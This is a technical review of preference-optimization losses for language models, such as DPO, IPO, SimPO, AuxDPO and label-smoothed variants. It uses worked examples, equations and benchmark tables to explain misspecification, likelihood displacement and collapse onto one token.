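Xu and colleagues suggest that as a pair's gap falls, the loss gives the pair more weight and training counteracts the fall, which would explain why collapsed gaps stop falling near 150. At β = 0.1, however, DPO's weight at a gap of 150 is less than a millionth of its starting size. They concede that their argument does not fully explain the accuracy pattern, and they did not measure the inner products. The sweep covers only variants of DPO, so it gives no direct evidence about interference under IPO or a hinge loss.

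### Leaving out the hardest pairs

If hard pairs disturb what a model learns from the rest, removing them should help. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, trained models with DPO on half of a dataset, measured the loss on each pair in the other half, and classed pairs with a high loss as hard. For four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, training on only the easiest 50% or 60% of pairs gave higher win rates than training on all of them.

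Mislabeled pairs do not seem to be the main reason, because flipping the labels of the hardest 40% did not help. Changing the learning rate did not help either. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. We would expect this if a larger model can separate more pairs without disturbing others, although Gao and colleagues did not measure interference. Concentration is an unlikely cause because they used β = 0.01, at which DPO's weight on a pair with a gap of 100 is still 54% of its starting size.

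*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends nearly the opposite. It keeps the pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps under an already trained model, on the grounds that they are the most informative.

### A model too small for its data

In the two-pair example, the damage was temporary because the parameters could satisfy both pairs. If they cannot satisfy all pairs at once, the minimum of the loss can itself have the wrong order, even with unlimited data. This is what happens in the three-response example from *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, in which DPO and IPO ranked the best response last. The rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and the model has a single parameter θ:

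π = (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1)/Z

The reference model has θ = 0, so each response has probability 1/3 and the mean reward is 1. Lowering θ would raise the mean reward by moving probability from the first response to the second, which is the best. But the first response's gap over the third is θ, while the second's gaps over the first and third are −2θ and −θ. Any step that widens the first response's gap over the third therefore narrows the other two gaps.

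Raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. The better response wins 73.1% of comparisons when the rewards differ by 1 and 88.1% when they differ by 2, which gives majorities of 46.2 and 76.2 percentage points. At θ = 0 every label has equal weight, so with 50 comparisons between the first and third responses and 5 for each other pair, the total push on θ is proportional to

50(0.462) − 2·5(0.462) − 5(0.762) = 14.7

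The push on θ is positive, so θ rises and the best response becomes less probable. DPO, IPO and the hinge are all convex in θ here, so their minima are also at θ > 0. With five comparisons for each of the other pairs, the reversal occurs when the first and third responses are compared at least 19 times. This threshold does not depend on β or τ, so the target gap is not the cause.

IPO's exact solution takes one more step. With τ = 1, the best gaps for the three pairs are 0.231, 0.231 and 0.381, so IPO minimizes

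50(θ − 0.231)² + 5(−2θ − 0.231)² + 5(−θ − 0.381)²

which gives θ = 7.34/75 = 0.098. This matches the published result, as does the DPO solution at β = 1. AuxDPO, in the last column, is the paper's proposed fix.

| Comparisons (1–2, 2–3, 1–3) | | DPO | IPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 50 | θ | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| | Probabilities | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.30, 0.33 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.30 |
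| | Mean reward | 0.895 | 0.969 | 1.199 |
| 10, 10, 10 | θ | −0.43 | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| | Probabilities | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 0.30, 0.37, 0.33 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.30 |
| | Mean reward | 1.17 | 1.03 | 1.20 |

With unbalanced counts, both DPO and IPO end below the starting reward of 1. IPO's reward falls less because its target is only 0.5 when τ = 1. At τ = 0.1, IPO's θ would be ten times as large and its mean reward would fall to 0.85. With balanced counts, both losses move θ in the right direction.

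The paper describes the failure as a projection. Near the reference model, the rewards this policy can represent are multiples of (1, −1, 0), which form a line. The true reward (1, 2, 0) is not on that line, even after adding a constant to all three entries. DPO finds the point on the line whose predicted win rates have the smallest KL divergence from the true ones, with each pair weighted by its number of comparisons. IPO uses the same weights but minimizes the squared distance to its best gaps. When one pair has most of the comparisons, the projection fits that pair at the expense of the others.

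If the true reward were on the line, DPO would recover it regardless of the counts, but IPO's solution would still depend on the counts, as it does when the scores are free.

### AuxDPO

RLHF avoids this failure if its reward model is accurate, because it weights each response by how often the policy generates it rather than by how often it was compared. In the example, the gradient of the mean reward at θ = 0 is −1/3, so RLHF lowers θ. AuxDPO is designed to reach the same solution without a separate reward model.

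It relies on the fact that different rewards can lead to the same RLHF policy. For small changes from the reference model, adding an offset δ(y) to each response's reward makes no difference to the RLHF solution if

Σ_y π_ref(y) · δ(y) · ∇log π_ref(y) = 0

AuxDPO trains such offsets together with the model's parameters, using the loss

AuxDPO: −log σ(βh + δ(chosen) − δ(rejected))

In the example, the gradients for the three responses are 1, −1 and 0, so the condition requires the first two offsets to be equal. The true reward then splits exactly:

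(1, 2, 0) = −0.5·(1, −1, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0)

The first part is the policy with θ = −0.5. The second is a set of offsets that account for the first two responses' average lead over the third, which the policy cannot represent. Because this solution fits every comparison, it no longer depends on how many times each one appears in the data.

AuxDPO matches RLHF only for large β, when the model stays close to the reference. At β = 1, the exact RLHF solution for this policy is about θ = −1, with a mean reward of 1.42, and AuxDPO moves only halfway to that solution.

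For a language model, AuxDPO stores two offsets per training pair, one for each response. When few parameters are trainable, it can enforce the condition exactly. For large models, it adds a penalty for violating the condition within each batch. It also caps the size of each offset at 1 and slightly rewards larger offsets to keep them from all shrinking to zero.

In the paper, Llama 3.1 8B was trained on either UltraFeedback or questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with ten answer options per question, and then scored on the accuracy of its generated answers to MMLU-Pro. Without preference training, the model answered 25.4% of the questions correctly.

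| Training data | DPO | IPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 27.1% | 31.7% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 46.6% | 47.2% | 52.0% |

AuxDPO also beat DPO at ranking held-out pairs on two smaller models. IPO beat AuxDPO in one of those tests, where Llama 3.2 1B was trained on UltraFeedback and ranked MMLU-Pro answers. AuxDPO's advantage over DPO was larger when only the last layer or a small LoRA adapter was trainable, as we would expect if AuxDPO compensates for a model that is too restricted.

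Whether AuxDPO works for the stated reason is less clear when all parameters are trainable. An 8-billion-parameter model has far more parameters than its dataset has responses, so the responses' gradients are usually linearly independent. In that case, only zero offsets satisfy the condition exactly, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. The offsets in the large-model version are nonzero because the penalty is soft and the loss rewards their size, so some of the gain may come from a different effect, such as a changing margin on each pair.

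The method also needs much more memory. In the 8-billion-parameter runs, AuxDPO occupied about 82 GiB on six of the eight GPUs, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

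## Why the chosen response can lose probability while the gap grows

The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it stays the same if both probabilities rise or fall by the same factor. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, concluded from this that DPO's best model is undefined, and that IPO's may be too because IPO controls the same ratio. Whether the chosen response's probability rises or falls as the gap grows depends on how the model's parameters connect the two responses.

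### One step on one pair

Write a for ∇log π(chosen) and b for ∇log π(rejected). A training step moves the parameters along w(h)·(a − b). To first order, each log-probability changes by the inner product of its own gradient with that step, where η is the learning rate:

change in log π(chosen) = η·w(h)·(a·a − a·b)

change in log π(rejected) = η·w(h)·(a·b − b·b)

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) calls this gradient entanglement, because each response's change depends on the other's gradient through a·b. This product acts within a pair, and the same kind of product between different pairs makes one pair disturb another.

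Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the gap, which is η·w(h) times the squared length of a − b. The gap therefore never shrinks while the weight is positive, but the probabilities of the two responses can move in three ways. The table uses η·w(h) = 0.1.

| Case | a·a | b·b | a·b | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | 4 | 9 | 2 | +0.2 | −0.7 | +0.9 |
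| Both fall | 4 | 9 | 5 | −0.1 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| Both rise | 9 | 4 | 5 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.3 |

In the second row, one step makes the chosen response about 10% less probable and the rejected one 33% less probable. The DPO loss falls in all three rows.

Both responses lose probability when a·b is larger than a·a but smaller than b·b. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be longer. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues often observed a longer rejected gradient. One reason may be that a token's gradient tends to be larger when the model assigns the token a low probability, so lowering the rejected response's probability also lengthens its gradient.

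### IPO on either side of its target

IPO applies the same update weight to both responses. When the gap is below the target, this weight is positive, so IPO has the same three cases as DPO under the same conditions. When the gap is above the target, the weight is negative and each probability moves in the opposite direction.

In the first row of the table, the desired case, IPO past its target lowers the probability of the chosen response and raises that of the rejected one. In the second row, where both responses had lost probability, it restores some of it to each. In the third, it lowers both. Overshooting therefore does the most obvious damage to pairs that training had been handling well.

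### Shared tokens after the point of difference

If each response is a single token and the model can adjust each token's score separately, the chosen response's probability always rises at first. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues work out the case in which the model considers M tokens equally likely and only its last layer is trainable. Up to a common factor, a·a and b·b are then 1 − 1/M and a·b is −1/M. Because a·b is negative, raising the chosen response's probability also lowers the rejected one's, and lowering the rejected one's also raises the chosen one's.

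Longer responses behave differently because the chosen and rejected responses share tokens. Any tokens before the first difference have identical contexts, so their gradients cancel. If the chosen response is "Positive sentiment" and the rejected one is "Negative sentiment", training raises the probability of "Positive" and lowers that of "Negative". It also raises the probability of "sentiment" after "Positive" and lowers it after "Negative". These two contexts are so similar that the two updates to "sentiment" push nearly the same parameters in opposite directions.

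The stronger push wins, and it comes from the context in which the model is less sure of the word. Suppose "sentiment" has probability 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.8 after "Negative", with a single alternative in each case. The gradients with respect to the two words' scores are (0.1, −0.1) and (0.2, −0.2). If both contexts use the same scores, this gives

a·a = 0.02, a·b = 0.04, b·b = 0.08

so the word's log-probability changes in proportion to −0.02 in the chosen response and −0.04 in the rejected one. On the same scale, the first word of the chosen response rises by 1 if "Positive" and "Negative" start out equally likely. It would take more than 50 such shared tokens to outweigh that rise. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.8, each shared token loses 0.16, and seven are enough.

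Yuan, Zeng and colleagues prove the general version for responses that differ in one token. Their proof assumes that the model assigns each later token at least as much probability after the chosen token as after the rejected one. If the opposite holds, the probabilities of the shared tokens rise in both responses.

### Training runs on summaries and sentiment labels

To see how common these cases are, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on TL;DR, a dataset of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, and tracked log-probabilities on held-out pairs. DPO made both responses less probable. SimPO and IPO lowered the average log-probability per token of both responses. The IPO runs used averages because the TRL training library implements IPO that way, although the original IPO loss sums log-probabilities over tokens. Losses with an extra term for the chosen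 response raised its probability.

They also built four datasets from tweets labeled positive or negative and trained GPT-2 small on them with DPO. The chosen answer gave the correct sentiment and the rejected one gave the opposite. Depending on the dataset, the answers were a single word ("Positive"), the word with a short suffix ("Positive sentiment"), the word with a long suffix ("Positive sentiment based on my judgement"), or a full sentence with shared words on both sides. The chosen answer gained probability only in the single-word dataset, and it lost more with the long suffix than with the short one. The similarity between the gradients for the chosen and rejected answers was negative for single words and rose with the length of the suffix. In the full sentences, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" opposed each other, while those for identical words were close to parallel.

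These results support the shared-token explanation, but the equations predicted the wrong direction in both suffix datasets. The measured a·b stayed below a·a, so the chosen answer's probability should have risen, but it fell. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation is too loose. Interference between pairs may also contribute, since every pair in a dataset has the same suffix and the equations cover only one pair at a time.

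### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities sum to one, so any probability a pair of responses loses goes to other responses. Razin and colleagues called the chosen response's decline "likelihood displacement". *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that they predict which datasets are at risk by measuring how similar the two responses' hidden states are. Hidden states are the internal vectors from which the model computes its next token.

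Some of the lost probability goes to responses that were already likely. Suppose the chosen response has probability 0.01, the rejected one 0.50 and a third response 0.49. Raising the chosen response's score by 1 and lowering the rejected one's by 1 widens the gap between them by 2, and the probabilities become 0.04, 0.26 and 0.70. The third response gains the most, although no rater compared it with anything. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

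The loss places no limit on how much probability a response outside the compared pairs can gain. Song, Swamy and colleagues, in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove this for both DPO and IPO with three responses, one of which the reference model never produces. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the best model's are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Multiplying the best model's first two probabilities by 0.37 and giving the rest to the third response yields 0.22, 0.15 and 0.63. The gap in log-probability between the two compared responses doesn't change, so neither does the loss, but the model now produces the third response most of the time.

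RLHF rules this out because it computes the KL penalty on responses the model itself generates, and the penalty on the third response would be infinite. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the penalty would be large but finite.

Song and colleagues therefore add that penalty to DPO, using samples from the model being trained. They call the method Hybrid Preference Optimization, or HyPO. An unrelated method that replaces negative reference gaps with zero has the same abbreviation. On TL;DR with Pythia 2.8B, Song and colleagues' method raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. It needs no reward model or extra labels, but it needs new samples throughout training. Generating samples typically takes 10 to 100 times as long as training on them, according to *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo,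 Li and Chen, 2025).

Guo and colleagues call the underlying problem likelihood underdetermination and try to solve it without sampling. They split the DPO loss into two parts. The first raises or lowers each response's probability according to its average win rate, and the second pulls the ratio π/π_ref toward the same value for all responses. The second part doesn't use labels, so it could cover every possible response, but ordinary DPO computes it only on the responses in the data.

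With the full second part, they prove that all responses outside the data end with the same ratio C at the minimum, if a minimum exists. Within the data, responses that raters favored end above C and the rest end below it. When a prompt has only one pair, this keeps the chosen response from falling below its reference probability. The ratios, weighted by reference probabilities, must average one, so the largest ratio, which belongs to the chosen response, is above one.

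Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so PRO treats everything outside the data as one combined response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labeled responses. This adds almost no computation. For long responses, the combined response has nearly all the probability both before and after training, so C is close to one and each labeled response's probability stays tied to its own reference probability. PRO does not constrain how probability moves among the responses it has combined.

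### When the fall is harmless

A fall in the chosen response's probability can be a sign of successful training. Suppose three responses have qualities of 1, 2 and 3 and are equally probable, and the model can only change their scores in proportion to quality. The data contain only the first two, with the second preferred. Once training has produced a score gap of 1 between those two, the probabilities are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The chosen response has lost more than a quarter of its probability, while the best response's probability has doubled.

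Song and colleagues prove that DPO can improve a model by lowering the probability of every response in the data while raising that of a better response outside it. The result requires the model's features to generalize correctly. If the number in the example measured length instead of quality, and the third response were too long, training would produce the same probabilities but a worse model.

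The decline also matters less when both responses are mediocre samples from an earlier version of the model than when the chosen response is one the model should give, such as a correct solution, a human demonstration or an answer from a stronger model. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues add that in safety training, it is a failure if a rejected response becomes more probable, even if the gap grows.

Training can also make the model worse on prompts where the reference model needed no change. *Explicit Preference Optimization* proves that no loss of this kind, including DPO and IPO, can improve a model where the reference is poor without making it worse where the reference already matched human preferences. If 80% of raters favor one of two responses and the reference already gives that response 80% of the time, IPO with τ = 0.1 still trains the model toward a gap of 3, which changes the odds from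 4:1 to 80:1.

### ECHO and the collapse onto one token

Li and colleagues found an extreme form of displacement in which a model ranks responses almost perfectly but can no longer write. They trained Llama 2 7B on 5,383 lists of four driving decisions, ranked by the severity of their consequences. They used a logistic ranking loss on the average log-probability per token, without a reference model. With two responses per list, this loss is SimPO without the margin.

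After 504 training steps, the model ranked the best response first in 99.5% of unseen lists. But 96% of its samples had degenerated, mostly into repetitions of the meaningless token "textt". That token had received 89% of the probability that other tokens lost. Fourteen of 17 base models collapsed in a similar way within six times this amount of training. Most collapsed onto one token, and two cycled through forms of one word.

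The cause is a shift in the model's final hidden state, the vector that its output layer converts into a score for each possible next token. Training moved this vector in nearly the same direction at every position, for every prompt and in both chosen and rejected responses. Adding the average shift to the base model lowered the log-probabilities of both kinds of response by 15 to 65 per token but changed the difference between them by only 0.2 to 2.7. The shift therefore has little effect on a ranking loss, which depends on that difference.

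Li and colleagues tested this explanation by intervention. Adding the shift to an untrained base model made the same token dominate on every held-out prompt, while random shifts of equal length did not. In a collapsed model, subtracting half of the shift's effect on the token scores reduced degenerate samples from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts. These results are much stronger evidence than a correlation between the shift and the collapse. They also distinguish the collapse from the squeezing effect, because the base model typically scored the dominant token 17 to 39 log-units below its top-scoring token.

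They call the relative size of the push the dose:

dose = (gain of the new token over the base model's first choice) / (the first choice's original lead)

If the first choice leads by 20 and the shift gives the new token an advantage of 24, the dose is 24/20, or 1.2, and the new token overtakes the first choice. In 510 snapshots from ten collapsing models, no token took over most positions while the median dose was below one. A dose above one isn't always enough to cause collapse, since Llama 3.2 3B reached 2.75 without collapsing.

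Different losses produced very different doses. Li and colleagues compare the losses by demand, the gap per token at which a pair's weight has fallen to about 1% of its starting size. The table shows runs on UltraFeedback. The second row starts from a Llama 3 8B model already trained to imitate example answers, and the other three start from Llama 2 7B. Each cell gives the result at the usual training length and then at three times that length. The win rate is how often a public reward model scores the trained model's samples higher than those of its starting model.

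| Loss | Demand | Dose | Degenerate samples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, with a reference model | 42 | 1.91, 4.53 | 99%, 99% | 26%, 17% |
| SimPO, from a fine-tuned model | 3.0 | 0.15, 0.19 | 1.3%, 0% | 63%, 34% |
| SimPO, all parameters trained | 2.4 | 0.33, 1.29 | 0.7%, 80% | 10%, 7% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.08, 0.12 | 3%, 1% | 68%, 66% |

The first row shows that a reference model doesn't prevent the collapse. DPO is safer because it sums log-probabilities over the whole response, about 182 tokens on average, so each token's log-probability needs to change only slightly. SimPO can damage a model without causing a collapse. At the usual length, less than 1% of the samples in the third row were repetitive or nearly empty, but many were strings of unrelated words, and the base model won 90% of comparisons.

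IPO was not among the losses tested, but the same reasoning applies. A target of 5 for the whole-response gap requires only about 0.03 per token, a tenth of what DPO requires. If the software averages over tokens, as TRL does, the same target requires 5 per token, about twice what SimPO requires. The original version should therefore be well protected from this collapse, but the averaged version may not be.

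Across 17 Llama 2 runs on UltraFeedback, models that ranked held-out pairs more accurately tended to write worse text. The rank correlation between ranking accuracy and win rate was −0.78 with one reward model as judge and −0.79 with another. Chen, Malladi and colleagues had already seen ranking accuracy rise while the win rate fell within a single DPO run. Several of the 17 models had collapsed, so the correlation doesn't imply that higher ranking accuracy usually makes a model worse, but it does mean that ranking accuracy can't be used to detect the failure.

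### Changing the balance between the two responses

Most fixes give the chosen and rejected responses different weights, w_c and w_r. The two changes become

chosen: η(w_c·a·a − w_r·a·b)

rejected: η(w_c·a·b − w_r·b·b)

When a·b and both weights are positive, the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls if

a·b/a·a < w_c/w_r < b·b/a·b

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, call this range the disentanglement band. For the pair in the first table whose responses both lost probability, the band runs from 1.25 to 1.8. DPO and IPO always have a ratio of 1, so their ratio is outside this band. The next table shows how this pair moves under two kinds of fix, in multiples of η.

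| Method | w_c, w_r | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1, 1 | −1.0 | −4.0 | +3.0 |
| DPO plus a likelihood term, early | 1.5, 1 | +1.0 | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| DPO plus a likelihood term, late | 0.6, 0.1 | +1.9 | +2.1 | −0.2 |
| DPO with rescaled gradients | 1.22, 0.82 | +0.8 | −1.2 | +2.0 |

A likelihood term, as in *SLiC-HF*, rewards the model for making the chosen response more probable. Contrastive Preference Optimization adds such a term to a logistic loss on the raw gap. (Yang and colleagues' method, also abbreviated CPO, works differently.) The term adds a constant, here 0.5, to w_c. Early in training, this brings the ratio into the band. But as the gap grows, the pairwise weight fades while the constant stays the same, so the ratio eventually leaves the band at the top. Both responses then rise, and on this pair the rejected one rises faster. With a hinge, this happens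 as soon as the pair reaches its margin, because only the likelihood term is left.

Training runs show the same pattern. In the TL;DR runs, every loss with such a term raised the chosen response's probability. Chen, Wu and colleagues found that CPO could raise the probability of both responses on Pythia 2.8B.

DPO-Positive, or DPOP, which Pal and colleagues proposed, applies its correction only after the chosen response has fallen below its reference probability:

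DPOP: −log σ(βh − λ·max(0, log π_ref(chosen) − log π(chosen)))

While the correction is active, the ratio stays at 1 + λ/β throughout training, because the correction is inside the logistic function and its gradient shrinks along with the rest. For the same reason, a large enough gap can leave the chosen response below its reference probability with little gradient to raise it.

Self-Play Preference Optimization, SPPO, replaces the target for the difference with a separate squared target for each response. In the simplified form that Yuan, Zeng and colleagues analyze, the loss is

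SPPO: (log π(chosen) − 1/β)² + (log π(rejected) + 1/β)²

where 1/β is very large. Shifting both log-probabilities by the same amount now changes the loss, so the two responses are no longer free to fall together at no cost. The ratio of weights is (1/β − log π(chosen))/(1/β + log π(rejected)). If 1/β is 1,000 and both log-probabilities are −150, the ratio is 1,150/850, or 1.35, which is inside the band for the example pair. In the TL;DR runs, SPPO raised the chosen response and lowered the rejected one. The price is that rejected responses fall less easily than under DPO.

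### Rescaling the gradients

A method can compute the ratio from the gradients instead of fixing it in advance. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues propose dividing each response's gradient by the gradient's length, which sets the ratio to the length of b divided by the length of a. For the example pair this is 1.5, the geometric mean of the band's endpoints. They also propose learning which tokens distinguish the two responses and leaving the rest out of the loss, so that shared tokens no longer interfere.

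Chen, Wu and colleagues reach the same ratio with reward calibration, which multiplies the chosen gradient by a factor and divides the rejected gradient by the same factor. To save time, they estimate the gradient lengths from the output layer or the last trainable layers and average the estimates over recent steps. Calibration increased the LoRA training time of Mistral 7B from 11 hours to 11.4, and the full training time of the much smaller Pythia 410M from 50 minutes to 59.

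On Mistral 7B, calibration raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. But SimPO scored 36.4 without calibration, so calibration evidently fixed a DPO run that had gone wrong. Calibration changed SimPO's score by only 0.01. On Qwen2.5 7B, the changes ranged from −0.05 to +1.33 across seven losses. Calibration seems to protect against bad runs but otherwise has little effect.

Calibration would not correct IPO once the gap exceeds IPO's target. The band assumes positive weights, but past the target both of IPO's weights are negative, and their ratio is still 1. Calibration would rebalance the weights without changing their signs. On the example pair, ordinary IPO past its target raises the probability of both responses, while calibrated IPO would lower the chosen response's probability and raise the rejected one's.

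Chen, Wu and colleagues also examine losses that don't use the gap between the two responses. In DIL-BCE, each response's weight depends only on how far its own probability has moved from the reference. If the chosen response's probability falls, its weight rises. This often keeps the ratio inside the band, but treating the responses separately doesn't guarantee good results. DDRO, another loss with separate terms, averaged only 16.5 on Mistral 7B before calibration and scored zero on two mathematics benchmarks.

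### SLIME's two margins

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, combine three terms and use no reference model. The first is a likelihood term for the chosen response. The second penalizes very low probabilities for tokens in the rejected response, since a rejected answer usually contains plenty of correct language. With their settings, this penalty is about 0.04 for a token with probability 0.29 and 2.1 for one with probability 0.01. The third term acts on the difference Δ between the two average log-probabilities per token:

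max(0, 1.5 − Δ) · σ(−2.5(Δ − 1))

The first factor is a hinge with a hard margin of 1.5, and the second is a soft margin centered on 1. Together they give an update weight of about 1.2 at Δ = 0, 0.8 at Δ = 1 and 0.3 at Δ = 1.4. When Δ is above 1.5, the weight is zero, as with an ordinary hinge, but the other two terms still apply, and both tend to raise the probability of the rejected response.

Afanasyev and Iov trained three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. The table gives scores on MT-Bench, where an AI judge grades answers in two-turn conversations on a scale of 1 to 10, and Arena-Hard, which measures win rates on difficult user requests.

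| Model | Benchmark | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | MT-Bench | 4.92 | 4.22 | 5.49 |
| | Arena-Hard | 11.1 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | MT-Bench | 5.30 | 5.72 | 5.93 |
| | Arena-Hard | 39.0 | 25.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | MT-Bench | 5.15 | 5.03 | 6.15 |
| | Arena-Hard | 11.8 | 0.7 | 13.1 |

SLIME has the best MT-Bench score on every model, while its Arena-Hard results are close to DPO's. Removing the likelihood term lowers Gemma's MT-Bench score the most, from 6.15 to 5.21. The score is 5.74 without the penalty on rejected tokens, 5.80 without the soft margin and 5.90 without the hard margin.

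The evidence for the two margins is weak. Changing the exponent in the rejected-token penalty from 2.5 to 2 or 3 also lowers the score, to 5.76 and 5.66, so differences of this size may be partly noise. The method has seven settings to tune, and each result comes from a single random seed.

### Penalizing the shift itself

Unlike the fixes so far, which act on probabilities, Li and colleagues' method acts on the hidden-state shift. They subtract the average shift before computing the rejected responses' scores, so enlarging that average can no longer lower the loss. They then penalize the length of the shift, its largest effects on token scores, or both, and keep a likelihood term for the chosen response.

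In three Llama 2 runs without this control, trained on the driving lists for three times the usual length, most of the displaced probability still went to one rare token. The share was 71% with a likelihood term alone and 81% with DPOP. With the control, the largest share was 20%, and it went to an ordinary token. Accuracy on held-out pairs stayed at 95%, within two percentage points of the runs without the control.

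The control's benefit for generated text is less clear. The run with only a likelihood term produced 2% degenerate samples, compared with 6% to 12% with the control. On UltraFeedback, the controlled run beat the base model on 65% of prompts, compared with 64% for the likelihood term alone and 66% to 68% for ordinary DPO. A model can therefore strongly favor one token on rejected text and still write acceptably when it generates its own.

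The penalty can also fail when training runs longer. In OLMo models trained for six times the usual length, a dominant token persisted because of changes specific to each position, which a penalty on the average shift does not affect. For one of the two OLMo models, Li and colleagues needed a further penalty on those changes.

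## Choosing the target gap

The effect of a target gap of 5 depends on whether the software sums log-probabilities over a response or averages them. The original IPO loss uses sums and TRL's version uses averages, so in TRL τ = 0.1 gives a target of 5 per token. For two 100-token responses, the total gap is then about 500, which multiplies the odds by about 10²¹⁷ instead of 148. At this length, an averaged loss needs τ = 10 to aim for the original total of 5.

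### Sums and averages

Two IPO results with the same τ are comparable only if both losses sum token log-probabilities or both average them. The library version can matter too. Argilla's tutorial series *RLHF and alternatives* warned that IPO required TRL's main branch because of a discrepancy.

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, chose a setting between these extremes for their IPO baseline. To get good results, they averaged over tokens, set β (their name for τ) to 0.8 and cut the learning rate to a tenth of the one they used for most other methods. This makes the target gap 0.625 per token, or about 62 between two 100-token responses.

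Averaging also changes which pairs look learned. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of a 200-token chosen response by 20 and that of a 50-token rejected response by 10. The summed gap is −10, so the chosen response has become less likely relative to the rejected one. Per token, the changes are −0.1 and −0.2, so the averaged gap is +0.1.

The best model changes as well. With sums, IPO multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends only on the response's average win rate w. With averages, the same derivation applies to the change per token, so a response of length L ends at

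π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(L(w/τ + k))

where the constant k makes the probabilities sum to one. If w/τ + k is −0.01, a 100-token response keeps 37% of its reference probability, while a 200-token response with the same win rate keeps only 14%.

A model must also reach a large per-token target mostly by lowering the log-probability of the rejected response. If the chosen response starts with an average log-probability of −1 per token, that average can rise by at most 1, because no probability exceeds one. To reach a target of 5, the rejected response's average must then fall by at least 4, which makes its typical token at least about 55 times less probable.

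### SimPO's margin per token

SimPO's loss is −log σ(βa − γ), where a is the chosen response's average per-token lead in log-probability over the rejected one. The target lead is γ/β, so it depends on both parameters. Mohri and Zhong used γ = 0.7 and β = 1, which sets the target where the chosen response's typical token is about twice as probable as the rejected one's. Xu and colleagues write the margin inside the bracket, as β(a − μ), and use μ = 0.5 and β = 0.1 in one of their methods. This is equivalent to γ = 0.05 in SimPO's notation, one fourteenth of Mohri and Zhong's value, although the target lead is 0.5 compared with their 0.7.

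The next table shows how γ changes the push when β = 1.

| Margin γ | 0 | 0.7 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update weight at a tie, as a share of its maximum | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Lead per token at which the weight is 1% of its value at a tie | 5.3 | 5.7 | 7.6 | 14.6 |

When γ is too small, SimPO is a plain logistic loss on average log-probabilities, and its gradient starts to shrink before the chosen response has a clear lead. This matters most when β is high. With β = 10 and no margin, the gradient weight falls to 1% at a lead of only 0.53 per token.

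When γ is too large, correctly ordered pairs produce updates almost as strong as those from reversed pairs. Rafailov and colleagues saw language models degenerate when every pair produced equally strong updates. With a large γ, the updates also continue until the per-token changes are very large, the condition under which Li and colleagues saw models collapse onto one token.

### Label smoothing creates a stopping point

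No value of the margin γ sets a gap at which training stops. Raising γ means the preferred response needs a larger lead before the update weight falls to a given level, but the weight stays positive at every lead. In runs by Xu and colleagues, SimPO drifted 82 times as far from the reference model as DPO did.

Label smoothing does create a stopping point. It treats each label as if it had a small probability ε of being wrong:

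(1 − ε)·(−log σ(z)) + ε·(−log σ(−z)), where z = βa − γ

The derivative with respect to z is σ(z) − (1 − ε). It is zero when σ(z) = 1 − ε, which means z = log((1 − ε)/ε), so training stops at

a = (γ + log((1 − ε)/ε))/β

Without a margin, this gap is log((1 − ε)/ε)/β, the same gap that DPO reaches when a share 1 − ε of raters favors the chosen response. With ε = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the gap is 29.4.

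Once σ(z) exceeds 1 − ε, the loss reduces the gap, but only weakly. The gradient weight is β(1 − ε − σ(z)), which for ε = 0.05 ranges from 0.95β for badly ordered pairs to −0.05β for well-separated ones. IPO's corrective gradient grows without limit as the gap widens beyond its target.

### TPO-S and TPO-H

Xu and colleagues add label smoothing to SimPO and call the result TPO-S, for Targeted Preference Optimization. They used the formula to set ε = 0.05 in advance. To test the formula, they trained an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs at five values of ε.

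| ε | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted gap | 46 | 35 | 29 | 22 | 14 |
| Final gap | 1605 | 1264 | 832 | 455 | 341 |
| Final divided by predicted | 35 | 36 | 28 | 21 | 25 |

The final gaps fall as ε rises, as predicted, but Xu and colleagues describe them as 25 to 35 times the formula's value. They attribute this to interactions between pairs, which they account for with a smaller effective β. That does not fit their earlier estimates, in which the effective β rose with the amount of data, from β/4.4 with 500 MATH examples to β/1.9 with the full dataset. Here the dataset is larger still, but the effective β would have to be about β/28.

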